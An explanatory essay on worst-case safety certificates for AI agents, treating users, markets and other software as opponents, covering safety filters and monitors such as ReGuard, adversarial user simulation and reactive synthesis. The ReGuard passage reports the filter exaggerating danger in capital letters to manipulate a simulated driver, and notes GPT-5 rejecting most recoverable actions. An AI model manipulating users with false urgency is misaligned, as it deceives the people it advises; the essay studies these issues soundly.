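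In the warehouse example with $D=8$, an agent that watches the stock is safe forever, but one that has to fix all its orders in advance can't guarantee safety for more than 12.5 days. By then customers could have moved the stock by 100 units in either direction, and no plan can allow for both. A method that approximates the game and lets the opponent choose the modelling error, as Sharpless and colleagues do with their linear models, may also find no safe states in a game that has some.

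A designer can usually tell a real finding from a modelling artefact by asking whether any real third party could carry out the opponent's best policy. The car that needs a gap of 500 metres loses only if the car ahead brakes until it is going backwards faster than sound, so the designer should correct the equations. The warehouse loses to customers who keep buying slightly more than the agent can order, which could happen in any busy season.

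The three-car game is harder to judge because a rear driver could accelerate into the car ahead but very rarely would. No certificate for a car confined to its lane can rule out that collision. The designer can let the car leave its lane, for instance onto a hard shoulder, or assume that the rear driver brakes and state that assumption in the certificate.

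## Users as opponents

A certificate for the middle car protects its passengers from other drivers. With a chatbot, the user is often both the person the certificate has to protect and the one whose behaviour can't be predicted. Bajcsy and Fisac's human-AI game nevertheless makes the user the opponent.

### The human-AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate the game with a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may take a metal one and put it in the microwave a few messages later. The instruction looks harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one message at a time would let it through. If the chatbot accounts for what the child might do next, it says to take a microwave-safe bowl.

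The game separates a user's values, which the AI should serve as well as it can, from the user's critical needs, which it must never violate. Physical injury and financial ruin are examples of failure.

The chatbot can't see the kitchen or know what the child is thinking, so the game tracks only the AI's internal state $z$. For a language model, $z$ can be the list of numbers that encodes the conversation so far. It changes according to

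$$z_{t+1}=f(z_t,u_t,d_t,o_t),$$

where $u$ is the AI's output, $d$ is the user's action (a message, a purchase or switching on the microwave) and $o$ is anything else the AI observes.

An AI cannot observe some failures. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may get no sign of how the remark affected the user. The game therefore uses an inferred failure set $F$, which contains every internal state in which the AI infers that the system *may* have failed.

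The opponent's action set is a bound $D(z)$ on what the user might do next, given what the AI knows. At one extreme it contains everything a person could do. The safe set has the same definition as before, with internal states in place of states of the world, and a virtual adversary chooses the user's actions. With $g(z)$ as the margin to failure, the value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\max_u\min_{d\in D(z)}\min\big\{g(z),\;\mathbb{E}_o\big[V(f(z,u,d,o))\big]\big\}.$$

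This is the Isaacs equation with an average over observations, and the averaging weakens the guarantee. Suppose the next value is 3 nine times out of ten and −1, which means failure, the rest of the time. The average is 2.6, so a state can count as safe even though one observation in ten leads to failure. To rule out failure, a designer has to use the worst observation instead of the average, which in effect lets the opponent choose the observations too.

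The paper's theorem concerns a safety filter with any fallback policy and a monitor that predicts whether that policy could still keep the system safe after a proposed action. If the monitor approves the initial state, the filtered AI never enters $F$, whatever its ordinary policy proposes and whatever the user does within $D(z)$. This guarantee holds even with a poor fallback policy, but the filter then interrupts more often.

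The theorem applies only if the monitor predicts correctly and the function $f$ describes how the internal state actually changes. Its conclusion is about $F$, so it protects the actual child only if $F$ includes every internal state in which the child may have come to harm.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect developers to learn these components from data, which they concede will probably limit developers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances do not rule out rare disasters. Bajcsy and Fisac report that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. Each week, a filter that failed one in a million of those users would have failed 100 people.

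### When the user can cause the harm alone

Bajcsy and Fisac model the user as an opponent who wants the user to come to harm. They stress that this odd model represents the worst case and doesn't reflect how often people do things. A child might microwave a metal bowl out of ignorance or out of spite, and the chatbot has to allow for that action in either case.

The model breaks down when the user can cause the harm without the AI. Suppose that in every state $z$ the bound $D(z)$ contains some action $d^*$ with

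$$f(z,u,d^*,o)\in F\quad\text{for every reply } u \text{ and observation } o.$$

If the bound allows the user an action $d^*$ that immediately causes a failure whatever the AI says, the worst-case user takes it. Then $V(z)<0$ for every $z$, and the safe set is empty. No AI policy is safe, including switching the AI off. Many serious harms fit this description. People can gamble away their savings, and a child can put a metal bowl in the microwave, without asking a chatbot.

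Games about physical collisions usually avoid this problem because a collision depends on the positions of both players. In one test in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, a robot vehicle must avoid a person who is trying to hit it. The person moves at a constant speed and chooses only how sharply to turn, so the robot is safe as long as it stays out of the person's reach.

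A chatbot's safe set can be empty even if the user does nothing. If the user could have come to harm since the last message without the AI detecting it, the AI can never rule out that the system has failed, so its internal state is always in $F$ by definition. The designer could count only harm that the AI has detected, but then an AI that detects less harm would have a larger safe set.

Narrowing the action bound is a possible reply within Bajcsy and Fisac's framework. They suggest the bound could exclude reckless behaviour, such as a harmful action by a user who, according to the AI's internal state, knows the consequences. The table applies three bounds to a short version of the microwave example, in which the chatbot replies once and the child then heats some food.

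| Chatbot's reply | The child may do anything | The child obeys instructions but may do anything they leave open | The child never microwaves metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a bowl" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Refuses to help | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Only the middle bound helps the designer decide what the chatbot should say. It is also a reason not to refuse, because a hungry child who gets no answer may use the microwave anyway.

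If the bound excludes knowingly harmful acts, a warning can make an unsafe state safe. Once the chatbot has told the child that metal is dangerous in a microwave, the bound no longer includes the child microwaving metal. But the certificate then depends on the AI's estimate of what the child understood. If the designer treats every warned user as aware of the danger, the easiest fallback policy is to attach a warning to everything.

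The exclusion can also leave out the users in most danger. One of the cases that motivate Bajcsy and Fisac's paper is a chatbot whose replies fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. A person who intends self-harm usually knows the consequences, so a bound that excludes knowingly harmful acts doesn't cover that person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that when nine chatbots were tested with simulated users in mental-health conversations, risk typically built up over several turns. A chatbot that looks several turns ahead might be able to prevent this, but a certificate that excludes these users gives the designer no reason to try.

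Somebody therefore has to decide which acts count as reckless. Bajcsy and Fisac want many people to have a say in defining the failure set. They list as sources explicit rules for everyone, common sense extracted from a language model, direct feedback from users (for instance about a severe allergy) and needs that the AI infers from a person's behaviour. As anecdotal evidence that a language model can supply such common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a user make popcorn in a covered bowl while the user's parents are out. GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

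Bajcsy and Fisac mention only designers in connection with the bound on user actions. Removing an action from that bound has much the same effect as removing the harm it causes from the failure set. Parents who insist that a kitchen fire counts as a failure gain little if the developer may assume that a warned child never starts one. The developer also has an interest in excluding actions, since each exclusion makes the product easier to certify and shifts blame to the user. In aircraft collision avoidance, the corresponding limits are on thrust and angle of attack, which engineers can measure, whereas recklessness is a matter of judgement. There is a good case for leaving that judgement to a regulator or another body that doesn't sell the product. Bajcsy and Fisac expect standards and regulatory oversight to be necessary, but they don't assign this decision to anyone.

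### ReGuard

Bajcsy and Fisac went on to supervise the development of ReGuard, the safety filter in the shopping test mentioned earlier. Pandya and colleagues described it in 2025, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Its value function is

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;g(x_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $x_t$ is the state of the world. The equation has no minimum over the user's actions, so the user is simply part of how the world responds to the AI. A footnote mentions a minimax version, but it deals with a different uncertainty. One internal state may fit several states of the world, and the AI would then have to be safe in all of them.

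ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it in simulators with a discounted safety equation like the one described earlier. It serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed towards a goal past two fixed obstacles. ReGuard reads a description of the scene and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Driving on its own, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter that received the car's exact position as numbers succeeded in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5 succeeded in 39.5%, with minimal reasoning and no special training. ReGuard also protected other driving agents better than a filter that could only stop them, because a stopped car never reached the goal.

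ReGuard's monitor approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback policy could recover, but it caught only 56% of those from which it could not. The 44% it missed are the errors that make a certificate unsound. GPT-5 caught 92% of the dangerous actions, but it also rejected 94% of the actions that the best fallback policy could have recovered from. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard's monitor overestimates the fallback policy, and they claim no formal guarantee.

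The shopping test is too small to establish much. ReGuard succeeded seven times out of eight, the same as GPT-4o, and ReGuard's base model succeeded five times without the safety training.

In the third test, ReGuard advises a driver and can affect the car only through the driver's decisions. A fixed language model plays the driver. One version has no special instructions, and the other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise picks a different action. ReGuard gives advice either at every step or only when its monitor flags what the driver is about to do.

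| Simulated driver | When ReGuard advises | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | Every step | 82.4% (untrained adviser) | 84.9% |
| Needs urgency | Every step | 42.9% (untrained adviser) | 53.3% |
| No special instructions | When the monitor objects | 44.9% (no adviser) | 64.2% |
| Needs urgency | When the monitor objects | 26.4% (no adviser) | 41.6% |

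The adviser's prompt contained the correct steering action and, for the second driver, an explanation that only urgent advice would work. Even so, 46.5% of the runs ended in failure when ReGuard advised this driver at every step.

These results are good evidence that a filter can learn from text which situations are dangerous, and can learn to steer a simulated person away from them. They provide very little evidence about users who adapt. Both drivers react to the advice, but neither changes how it reacts, so an urgent warning works as well the hundredth time as the first. With the second driver, ReGuard intervened at 72.4% of time steps, and a real driver who heard urgent warnings that often might well stop believing them.

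A fixed rule of this kind also rewards exaggeration. For the second driver, ReGuard exaggerated the danger of an obstacle and put its advice in capital letters. Its training rewarded safe outcomes whether or not the urgency was genuine. Bajcsy and Fisac worry about AI systems that exploit the way users respond, and they hope a filter that has to allow for every plausible reaction will be harder to misuse in this way. ReGuard loses that protection when its prompt describes the one reaction it has to handle.

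### Putting an adaptive user back

Simulated users can be easier for an agent to deal with than even average people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and stay polite, while people wrote short messages and complained when things went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like these people, it improved on some measures, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

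A tester can make simulated users harder to deal with by searching for difficult behaviour. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, optimise a simulated customer separately against each agent and task. The customer plans each message in light of the conversation so far, and its score is

$$-(\text{share of subtasks completed})-5\cdot(1\text{ if the conversation is invalid, otherwise }0).$$

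A conversation is valid if the customer gives all the necessary information, behaves plausibly and pursues the assigned goal. Valid conversations score between −1 and 0 and invalid ones between −6 and −5, so the customer can't score well by behaving absurdly. The validity rule works like a bound on the customer's actions that allows customers to be difficult but not to sabotage the conversation.

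On a set of retail tasks, these customers reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of succeeding in all four of four conversations from 29.6% to 11.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 32% to 10%. Customers optimised against two other models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tester with a fixed set of difficult customers could have missed its weaknesses. A common tactic was to withhold a detail until later in the conversation.

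This search tests an agent much better than a cooperative customer does, but it doesn't provide a certificate. It tries only 20 conversations per task, and as with any trained opponent, a stronger one might still make the agent fail. The test also counts an unfinished task as a failure, even if it harms no one.

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, put a reacting user into the safety calculation itself. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it displace human relationships. The chatbot estimates the current stage from the user's messages and chooses a type of reply, such as encouraging companionship or maintaining boundaries. Each candidate user model $\theta$ gives the odds that a type of reply moves the user to another stage. The chatbot may follow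 a plan only if

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Pr_{\theta}\big(\text{no harmful stage in the next } L \text{ turns}\mid\text{plan}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The minimum covers uncertainty about which kind of user the chatbot is talking to, but each $\theta$ stays the same for the whole plan. Suppose one candidate user has a 10% chance of reaching a harmful stage after a joke, another has the same chance after sympathy, and neither is at risk otherwise. A plan to joke and then sympathise is safe with probability 90% for either user. A user who can respond like the first to the joke and like the second to the sympathy is at risk both times, so the plan is safe with probability only 81%. With $\delta=15\%$, the plan passes the test even though it falls short of the required 85% for this user.

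The tolerance also resets every turn, because the chatbot carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one. If $\delta$ is 5% and the first step of every plan uses all of it, every plan passes, but the total risk after ten turns is about 40%.

A designer could deal with both problems by choosing the worst model again at each turn and counting the risk over the whole conversation. If the stage $s$ is known, the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm for $k$ more turns is

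$$V_k(s)=\max_u\min_\theta\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,u)\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

with $V_k=0$ in harmful stages and $V_0=1$ in all others. The user is then an opponent again, limited to the reactions in the candidate models. The certificate would accept some risk of failure, and it would hold only for people whose reactions those models cover.

Evidence about such reactions is hardest to get for the most vulnerable users. *SimAI* (2026) presents simulated users, whose behaviour changes over a long conversation, for studying how chatbots reinforce delusions and emotional dependence. Researchers can use them to repeat dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them, but nobody has yet checked whether the safety findings also hold for real users.

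## Markets as an opponent

A trading agent may deal with thousands of people at once, but it interacts with them only through prices. The designer can therefore model the opponent as choosing prices, without modeling what any trader knows or wants. Failure is also easy to define as the agent being unable to pay what it owes.

Suppose the agent has sold a call option on one share. The option gives its buyer the right to purchase the share for 100 dollars, the strike price, on a fixed date. If the share costs 125 dollars on that date, the buyer uses the option and the agent owes the buyer 25 dollars. If it costs less than 100, the buyer doesn't use the option and the agent owes nothing. At a final share price of $S$, the agent owes $f(S)=\max(S-100,0)$. The agent can hedge by holding some shares, bought partly with borrowed money, so that its gains on them help pay the buyer.

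Kolokoltsov (2011), in *Game theoretic analysis of incomplete markets*, treats this as a game between an investor and Nature. On each trading date the investor chooses a number of shares $\gamma$, and Nature then multiplies the price by any number from $d$ to $u$. A strategy is a hedge if it covers the obligation for every allowed sequence of prices. The hedge price $H_n(S)$ is the smallest wealth from which a hedge exists with $n$ trading dates left, so the safe set contains the states in which the agent's wealth is at least $H_n(S)$. Without interest,

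$$H_n(S)=\min_{\gamma}\;\max_{dS\le S'\le uS}\big[H_{n-1}(S')-\gamma(S'-S)\big],\qquad H_0=f.$$

The bracket is the wealth the agent needs now if the next price is $S'$. The formula is the Isaacs equation solved for wealth. The opponent picks the price that requires the most wealth, and the agent picks the holding that minimizes this amount.

In the interval market model, a price $S$ can move to any value between $dS$ and $uS$ in one step, whereas the older binomial model allows only those two prices. *The Interval Market Model in Mathematical Finance* (Bernhard, Engwerda and colleagues, 2013) collects results from several researchers who arrived at the model independently around 2000. One part of the book computes hedge prices as "guaranteed capture basins", the sets of starting states from which a portfolio can reach a target while respecting constraints on the way. This is a reach-avoid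 game with the payoff as the target.

### Why the worst prices lie at the ends

Let the share cost 100 dollars today, and let the next and final price be anything from 80 to 125. An agent with capital $x$ and $\gamma$ shares covers the obligation at the two ends if

$$x+25\gamma\ge 25,\qquad x-20\gamma\ge 0.$$

The smallest capital that satisfies both is 11.11 dollars, with 0.556 shares. The agent borrows 44.44 dollars to buy them. If the price stays at 100, it owes nothing and keeps the 11.11 dollars.

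Checking the two ends is enough because the payoff is convex: a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The hedge's gain is a straight line, so subtracting it leaves a convex function, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. *From Black-Scholes to Online Learning* (Lam and Liu, 2018) extends this to many trading dates, where the capital is the same as in the binomial model.

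They also prove that the capital equals the highest average payoff over all probabilities that make the average price change zero. In the example, these are 4/9 for a price of 125 and 5/9 for 80, and the average payoff is $25\cdot 4/9=11.11$. No hedge can start with less, because trading gains average zero under these probabilities, so the starting capital has to cover the average payoff. The probabilities come from the worst-case calculation, not from an assumption that prices are random.

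The shortcut fails for other payoffs. Suppose a contract costs the agent 10 dollars if the final price is between 95 and 105, and nothing otherwise. A designer who checks only 80 and 125 would certify an agent with no money, even though it could not pay the 10 dollars if the final price were 100.

Checking only the binomial model can also fail for a call option if the agent doesn't hedge optimally. With two trading dates and the same range of 80% to 125% on each, the required capital is still 11.11 dollars. Suppose the agent starts with the right hedge but, to save effort, adjusts it only after the price has moved by at least 10%. This strategy covers the obligation on all four paths of the binomial model. But if the price goes from 100 to 109 and then to 136.25, the agent still holds 0.556 shares, and its portfolio is worth 31.25 dollars when it owes 36.25. Bernhard and colleagues warn that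 the binomial model may severely underestimate the cost of a given hedging strategy.

### Wider ranges

The certified capital grows with the range of prices the opponent may choose from. If the price can rise or fall by a factor of up to $m$, the agent needs $100(m-1)/(m+1)$ dollars and holds $m/(m+1)$ shares.

| Allowed next price | Certified capital | Shares held | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 125 | 11.11 | 0.556 | 44.44 |
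| 50 to 200 | 33.33 | 0.667 | 33.33 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 81.82 | 0.909 | 9.09 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 98.02 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

As the lower end of the range approaches zero and the upper end approaches infinity, the capital tends to 100 dollars, the price of the share, and the hedge tends to one whole share with no borrowing. An agent that owns the share can always hand it over, so the certificate remains sound. But nobody would pay 100 dollars for the right to buy a share at 100 dollars when the share itself costs 100 dollars, so the agent can be certified only for options it will never sell.

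Both the upper and lower limits on the price have to be removed. If the price could rise without limit but never fall below 80 dollars, 20 dollars would be enough, because the agent could safely borrow the other 80 to buy the share.

An agent that trades more often needs less capital for the same overall price range. If the price on each of three dates can be anywhere from 80% to 125% of the previous price, the final price can be anywhere from $51.20 to $195.31. An agent that adjusts its hedge on every date needs $16.60, while one that trades only at the start needs $32.27.

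### Volatility inside a band

If the agent trades more often but the range per trade stays the same, the opponent gets more moves of the same size. With 100 trading dates at 80% to 125% each, the capital is already about 73 dollars. A useful model therefore has to narrow the range when trades are closer together. The usual measure of move size is volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the share's percentage change over a year. Typical moves over $1/n$ of a year are smaller than those over a full year by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

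With moves limited in this way, an adversarial market can require no more hedging capital than a random one. The Black-Scholes formula of 1973 prices an option by assuming that the share price fluctuates randomly with a known volatility. Abernethy, Frongillo and Wibisono (2012), in *Minimax Option Pricing Meets Black-Scholes in the Limit*, let an adversary choose the fluctuations instead and show that, as trading becomes more frequent, the capital needed to hedge the option tends to the Black-Scholes price. Lam and Liu get the same limit for convex payoffs but a different one for other payoffs, because the adversary can then gain by varying the volatility.

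A designer rarely knows the volatility exactly. Avellaneda, Levy and Paras, in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, assume only that it stays between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, limits that could come from past extremes. Without interest, the required capital $V(S,t)$ satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{\sigma_{\min}\le\sigma\le\sigma_{\max}}\tfrac12\sigma^2S^2\,\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial S^2}=0,\qquad V(S,T)=f(S).$$

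The opponent picks the highest volatility where $V$ curves upwards and the lowest where it curves downwards. If $V$ is smooth, the agent should hold $\partial V/\partial S$ shares. Its wealth then changes at least as favourably as $V$ at every moment, since the equation makes

$$-\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\tfrac12\sigma^2S^2\,\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial S^2}\Big)\ge 0$$

for every volatility in the band. An agent that starts with $V$ dollars therefore always has at least $V$, which is forward invariance again.

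For a call option, $V$ curves upwards everywhere, so the capital is the Black-Scholes price at $\sigma_{\max}$. Frey and Sin, in *Bounds on European Option Prices under Stochastic Volatility*, show that for a wide class of bounded models no cheaper hedge exists. For a one-year option with price and strike 100:

| Highest allowed volatility | Certified capital | Shares held at the start |
|---|---|---|
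| 20% | 7.97 | 0.540 |
| 40% | 15.85 | 0.579 |
| 100% | 38.29 | 0.691 |
| 200% | 68.27 | 0.841 |
| 400% | 95.45 | 0.977 |

A band with a realistic upper limit leaves the agent a hedge it could use, but the band may still be too wide for a dealer to do business. A dealer who certifies both sides of the trade with a volatility band of 10% to 40% would buy the option for at most 3.99 dollars and sell it for at least 15.85. Herrmann, Muhle-Karbe and Seifried (2016), in *Hedging with Small Uncertainty Aversion*, point out that a market maker with such a wide gap won't find customers in a competitive market, and that artificially narrowing the band raises the risk that the true volatility falls outside it. They prefer to penalise implausible models gradually instead of setting a sharp cutoff.

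An agent certified for 20% volatility ends up about 4 dollars short on average if volatility is outside the band, at 30%, and the price has no trend. The equation also assumes that prices move without jumps. If the share jumps from 100 to 140 just after the agent sells the option, it has less than 30 dollars to cover an option worth at least 40. Kolokoltsov concedes that his method works only if price movements are reasonably bounded, and that big jumps need separate treatment.

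With several assets, the opponent chooses their correlations as well as their volatilities, and the grid needed to compute the worst case soon becomes too large. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. A trained opponent may understate the worst-case loss, so a certificate also needs an upper bound on that loss. *A posteriori error bounds for the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) seeks error bounds of this kind. The policy-gradient paper's definition of required capital also lets the trading strategy depend on the volatility scenario, which a real agent doesn't know in advance.

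### Theorems that leave only the trivial hedge

In many popular models of share prices, volatility is random and can exceed any level. Frey and Sin consider a market without trading costs in which volatility stays positive and finite, follows a continuous random process with sufficiently regular coefficients, and has some randomness of its own that the share price doesn't reveal. They also assume that the model has at least one consistent set of pricing probabilities. Under these assumptions, the cheapest hedge that is certain to cover a call option is to buy the share.

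*Super-replication in stochastic volatility models under portfolio constraints* (Cvitanić, Pham and Touzi, 1999) also covers other payoffs. In its results, the required capital depends on whether volatility is bounded away from zero or infinity. As Frey and Sin describe the unbounded case, the capital is the smallest concave function (a convex function turned upside down) on or above the payoff, evaluated at today's price. This result assumes that the share price and its volatility together follow a two-dimensional diffusion (a continuous random process without memory), and that the coefficients and payoff meet fairly strong regularity conditions. For a call with any strike, the function is $S$.

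The same limit appears even when volatility is known and constant, if trading costs money. In *There is no Nontrivial Hedging Portfolio for Option Pricing with Transaction Costs*, Soner, Shreve and Cvitanić (1995) add to the Black-Scholes model a cost proportional to the value of each trade, and prove that the cheapest way to cover a call with certainty is to buy one share and hold it.

Guasoni, Rásonyi and Schachermayer (2008), in *Consistent price systems and face-lifting pricing under transaction costs*, show that the result depends little on the Black-Scholes model. They assume that the price is continuous and positive and has conditional full support, meaning that from any moment on it has some chance of staying close to any continuous path. For payoffs that are bounded below and do not jump upwards at a single price, the required capital tends to the same smallest concave function as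 the proportional cost shrinks to zero. *Super-Replication with Fixed Transaction Costs* (2016) also arrives at buying and holding for convex payoffs when each trade has a flat fee, under the same condition on prices.

Under conditional full support, guaranteeing a hedge with certainty is almost as hard as guaranteeing it against a worst-case opponent. The price might follow nearly any path, so the hedge must work even on paths that swing back and forth arbitrarily often, and the agent pays for every adjustment. Without trading costs, the agent could use the known volatility to keep up with the swings. Guasoni and colleagues object that such cost-free results depend on fine features of price paths that nobody can easily test and that tiny measurement errors would change. A volatility band relies on the same features, so it doesn't make the certificate valid once continuous trading has a cost.

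A limit on price moves between trading dates can keep a transaction fee from raising the required capital by much. In the one-date example with prices from 80 to 125, a 1% fee on the initial purchase raises it only from 11.11 to 11.67 dollars. The designer has to justify the limit, but anyone can check it against recorded prices.

Changing the obligation also helps, for example by capping the contract's payout at 50 dollars. The smallest concave function above this payoff is $S/3$ up to a price of 150 and 50 beyond it. At a price of 100, the agent therefore needs 33.33 dollars, even with unbounded volatility. This buys a third of a share, which is enough to cover any payout. Frey and Sin's theorem assumes an agent that trades only in the share and cash, and they note that trading in other options may make a perfect hedge possible again.

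### Whether the market is out to get the agent

Most people whose trades set a share price have never heard of the agent. They are saving for retirement or paying bills, and their trades hurt the agent only by accident. If someone pushes a price well below what a share is worth, other traders can profit by buying, which limits how far the price falls. For an agent too small to move prices, the interval model describes a bounded disturbance rather than an opponent.

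An opponent that can choose the share's average return will set it below the bank's interest rate when the investor holds shares, and above it when the investor bets against them. *A note on the worst case approach for a market* (Zawisza, 2018) reports Øksendal and Sulem's finding that the investor in a game of this kind should keep everything in the bank. Zawisza's own model adds a random interest rate, and there the investor should hold some other assets, such as bonds that gain value when rates fall. These holdings protect against changes in the rate and don't depend on how much the assets have tended to earn. This advice is far too pessimistic for an ordinary saver, since no one sets average returns to harm a particular investor.

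Traders sometimes target one another. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) study large traders who learn that another large trader has to sell. They sell too, which drives the price down further, and then buy back at the lower price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose positions other firms allegedly traded against in 1998. They find that predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the victim's position is large compared with what other traders can buy, and that it is most intense when there are few predators.

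In their model the price is

$$p=\mu-\lambda(Q-X),$$

where $\mu$ is the share's expected final value, $Q$ the number of shares in existence and $X$ the number that large traders hold. Everyone else holds the remaining $Q-X$ shares and will take more only at a lower price. Let $\mu=100$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $Q-X=200$, so the price is 80. An agent with 100 shares is worth 8,000 dollars on paper. If it sells them all, the price falls steadily to 70 and it receives 7,500.

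If a rival sells 50 shares first, the price drops to 75, and the agent's sale takes it to 65. The rival then buys its shares back as the price recovers to 70. The agent receives only 7,000 dollars, and the rival makes 500. The rival's profit comes entirely from the agent's forced sale, because without it the rival would have bought back at the same average price at which it sold.

A safety rule can create the forced sale. Suppose the agent's filter sells everything when the price falls to 75. The rival can then trigger the rule by selling 50 shares and collect the 500 dollars, even though the agent's finances were sound. A designer who models prices as noise would see this filter as a precaution and miss that a rival can exploit it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that predation can push an otherwise solvent trader into distress, and they list stop-loss orders and other risk management strategies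 among the reasons rivals can foresee a sale.

Secrecy makes such an attack less likely, so Brunnermeier and Pedersen see predation as an argument against very strict disclosure rules for traders. But hiding a deterministic policy does not enlarge the worst-case safe set, by the replay argument, because a rival who sells 50 shares for unrelated reasons triggers the same rule.

### When the agent moves the price

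The agent's own trades can do damage even when no other trader is trying to exploit it. An agent that has sold call options must buy shares as the price rises and sell them as it falls. If these trades move the price, the next price depends on the agent's action as well as the opponent's, and a range measured before the agent started trading no longer bounds it.

Suppose the agent has sold $N$ options, each of which requires $\Gamma$ more shares when the price rises by a dollar, and that every share it buys raises the price by $\lambda$ dollars. An outside rise of one dollar makes the agent buy $N\Gamma$ shares, which adds $k=\lambda N\Gamma$ dollars to the price. That rise calls for further purchases, and so on. The total rise is

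$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}\qquad\text{if } k<1.$$

For the one-year option at 20% volatility, $\Gamma$ is about 0.02 when the price is near 100. With $\lambda$ at one cent, an agent that has sold 1,000 options enlarges every price move by a quarter. An agent that has sold 2,500 doubles every move, which raises volatility from 20% to 40%, and the certified 7.97 dollars per option is then only about half of what it needs. At 5,000 options, $k$ reaches 1 and the agent's purchases never catch up with the price.

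Something similar happened in the stock market crash of 1987. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, which sells shares as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a minimum value. The Brady Report, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, found that this mechanical selling encouraged aggressive traders to sell in anticipation of more, and that their sales set off further selling by the institutions. The institutions' rule was a kind of safety filter, and it relied on the market absorbing their trades. A certificate for a large trading agent therefore has to include the agent's price impact in $f(x,u,d)$, along with that of any other agents likely to follow the same rule at the same time.

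## Other software as an opponent

Agents also deal with other programs, such as payment services, file systems and other agents. A program's moves are often easier to list than a trader's or a user's, because its documentation may name every reply it can send. If the program has finitely many possible replies and states, the deletion method from the shop game can solve this game.

### Programs that must work in every environment

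Computer scientists study such games under the name reactive synthesis. A specification sets out how a program must respond to its inputs, and a synthesis tool either produces a program that meets it or shows that none exists. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recount that two earlier attempts ignored the adversarial side of the problem. They asked only whether some inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ satisfy the specification $\varphi$ together. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, instead sought a program $F$ that succeeds whatever the inputs are:

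$$\exists F\;\forall x:\;\varphi(x,F(x)).$$

A specification is realisable if some program can satisfy it for every possible sequence of inputs, with its output at each moment depending only on the inputs so far. A specification that requires a program to output today the input it will receive tomorrow is not realisable, although a lucky guess could satisfy it on any given day.

*Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) gives the example of an arbiter, a program that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource. It must never let two clients use the resource at once, and every client that requests the resource must eventually get it. The arbiter can't force a client to release the resource, so a client that never does so keeps the others waiting forever, and the specification is unrealisable.

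An unrealisable specification is the counterpart of an empty safe set, because for every program the designer could write, some environment makes it violate the specification. The arbiter could still prevent collisions, for instance by never admitting anyone.

In the worst case, the time needed to solve the general problem grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$ with the length $n$ of the specification, so adding one symbol can square the running time. Bloem and colleagues avoid much of this computation with a restricted form of specification called GR(1), in which the program must keep achieving certain goals as long as the environment keeps meeting certain conditions. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of states, although that number can be enormous. Large reasoning models now outperform dedicated synthesis tools, according to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), and a model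 checker can test the programs they write.

Designers have begun to apply these methods to language-model agents. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a filter that turns the rules in a procedural manual into requirements on the order of tool calls and blocks calls that would violate them.

### Assumptions that restore a solution

Pnueli makes the arbiter's specification realisable by assuming that no client keeps the resource forever. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) studies how to find such assumptions automatically. It replaces an unrealisable specification $\varphi$ with $\psi\to\varphi$, which requires the program to satisfy $\varphi$ only if the environment satisfies the assumption $\psi$.

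One example comes from hardware design. A program receives requests and cancellations, and must grant every request at some later step. It must not grant anything in the step right after a cancellation or another grant. An environment that cancels at every step prevents the program from granting any request.

| Assumption about the environment | Result |
|---|---|
| It never cancels | Realisable, but the program can ignore the cancel signal altogether |
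| For every request, there is a step without a cancellation, either at the time of the request or later | Still unrealisable |
| For every request, there is a step without a cancellation after the request | Realisable |

The second assumption fails because the environment can make a request without cancelling and then cancel at every later step. The program can meet this request only by granting it immediately. But if it does, the environment can make a second request at the moment of the grant, again without cancelling, and cancel from then on. The program can't issue two grants in a row, so it never grants the second request.

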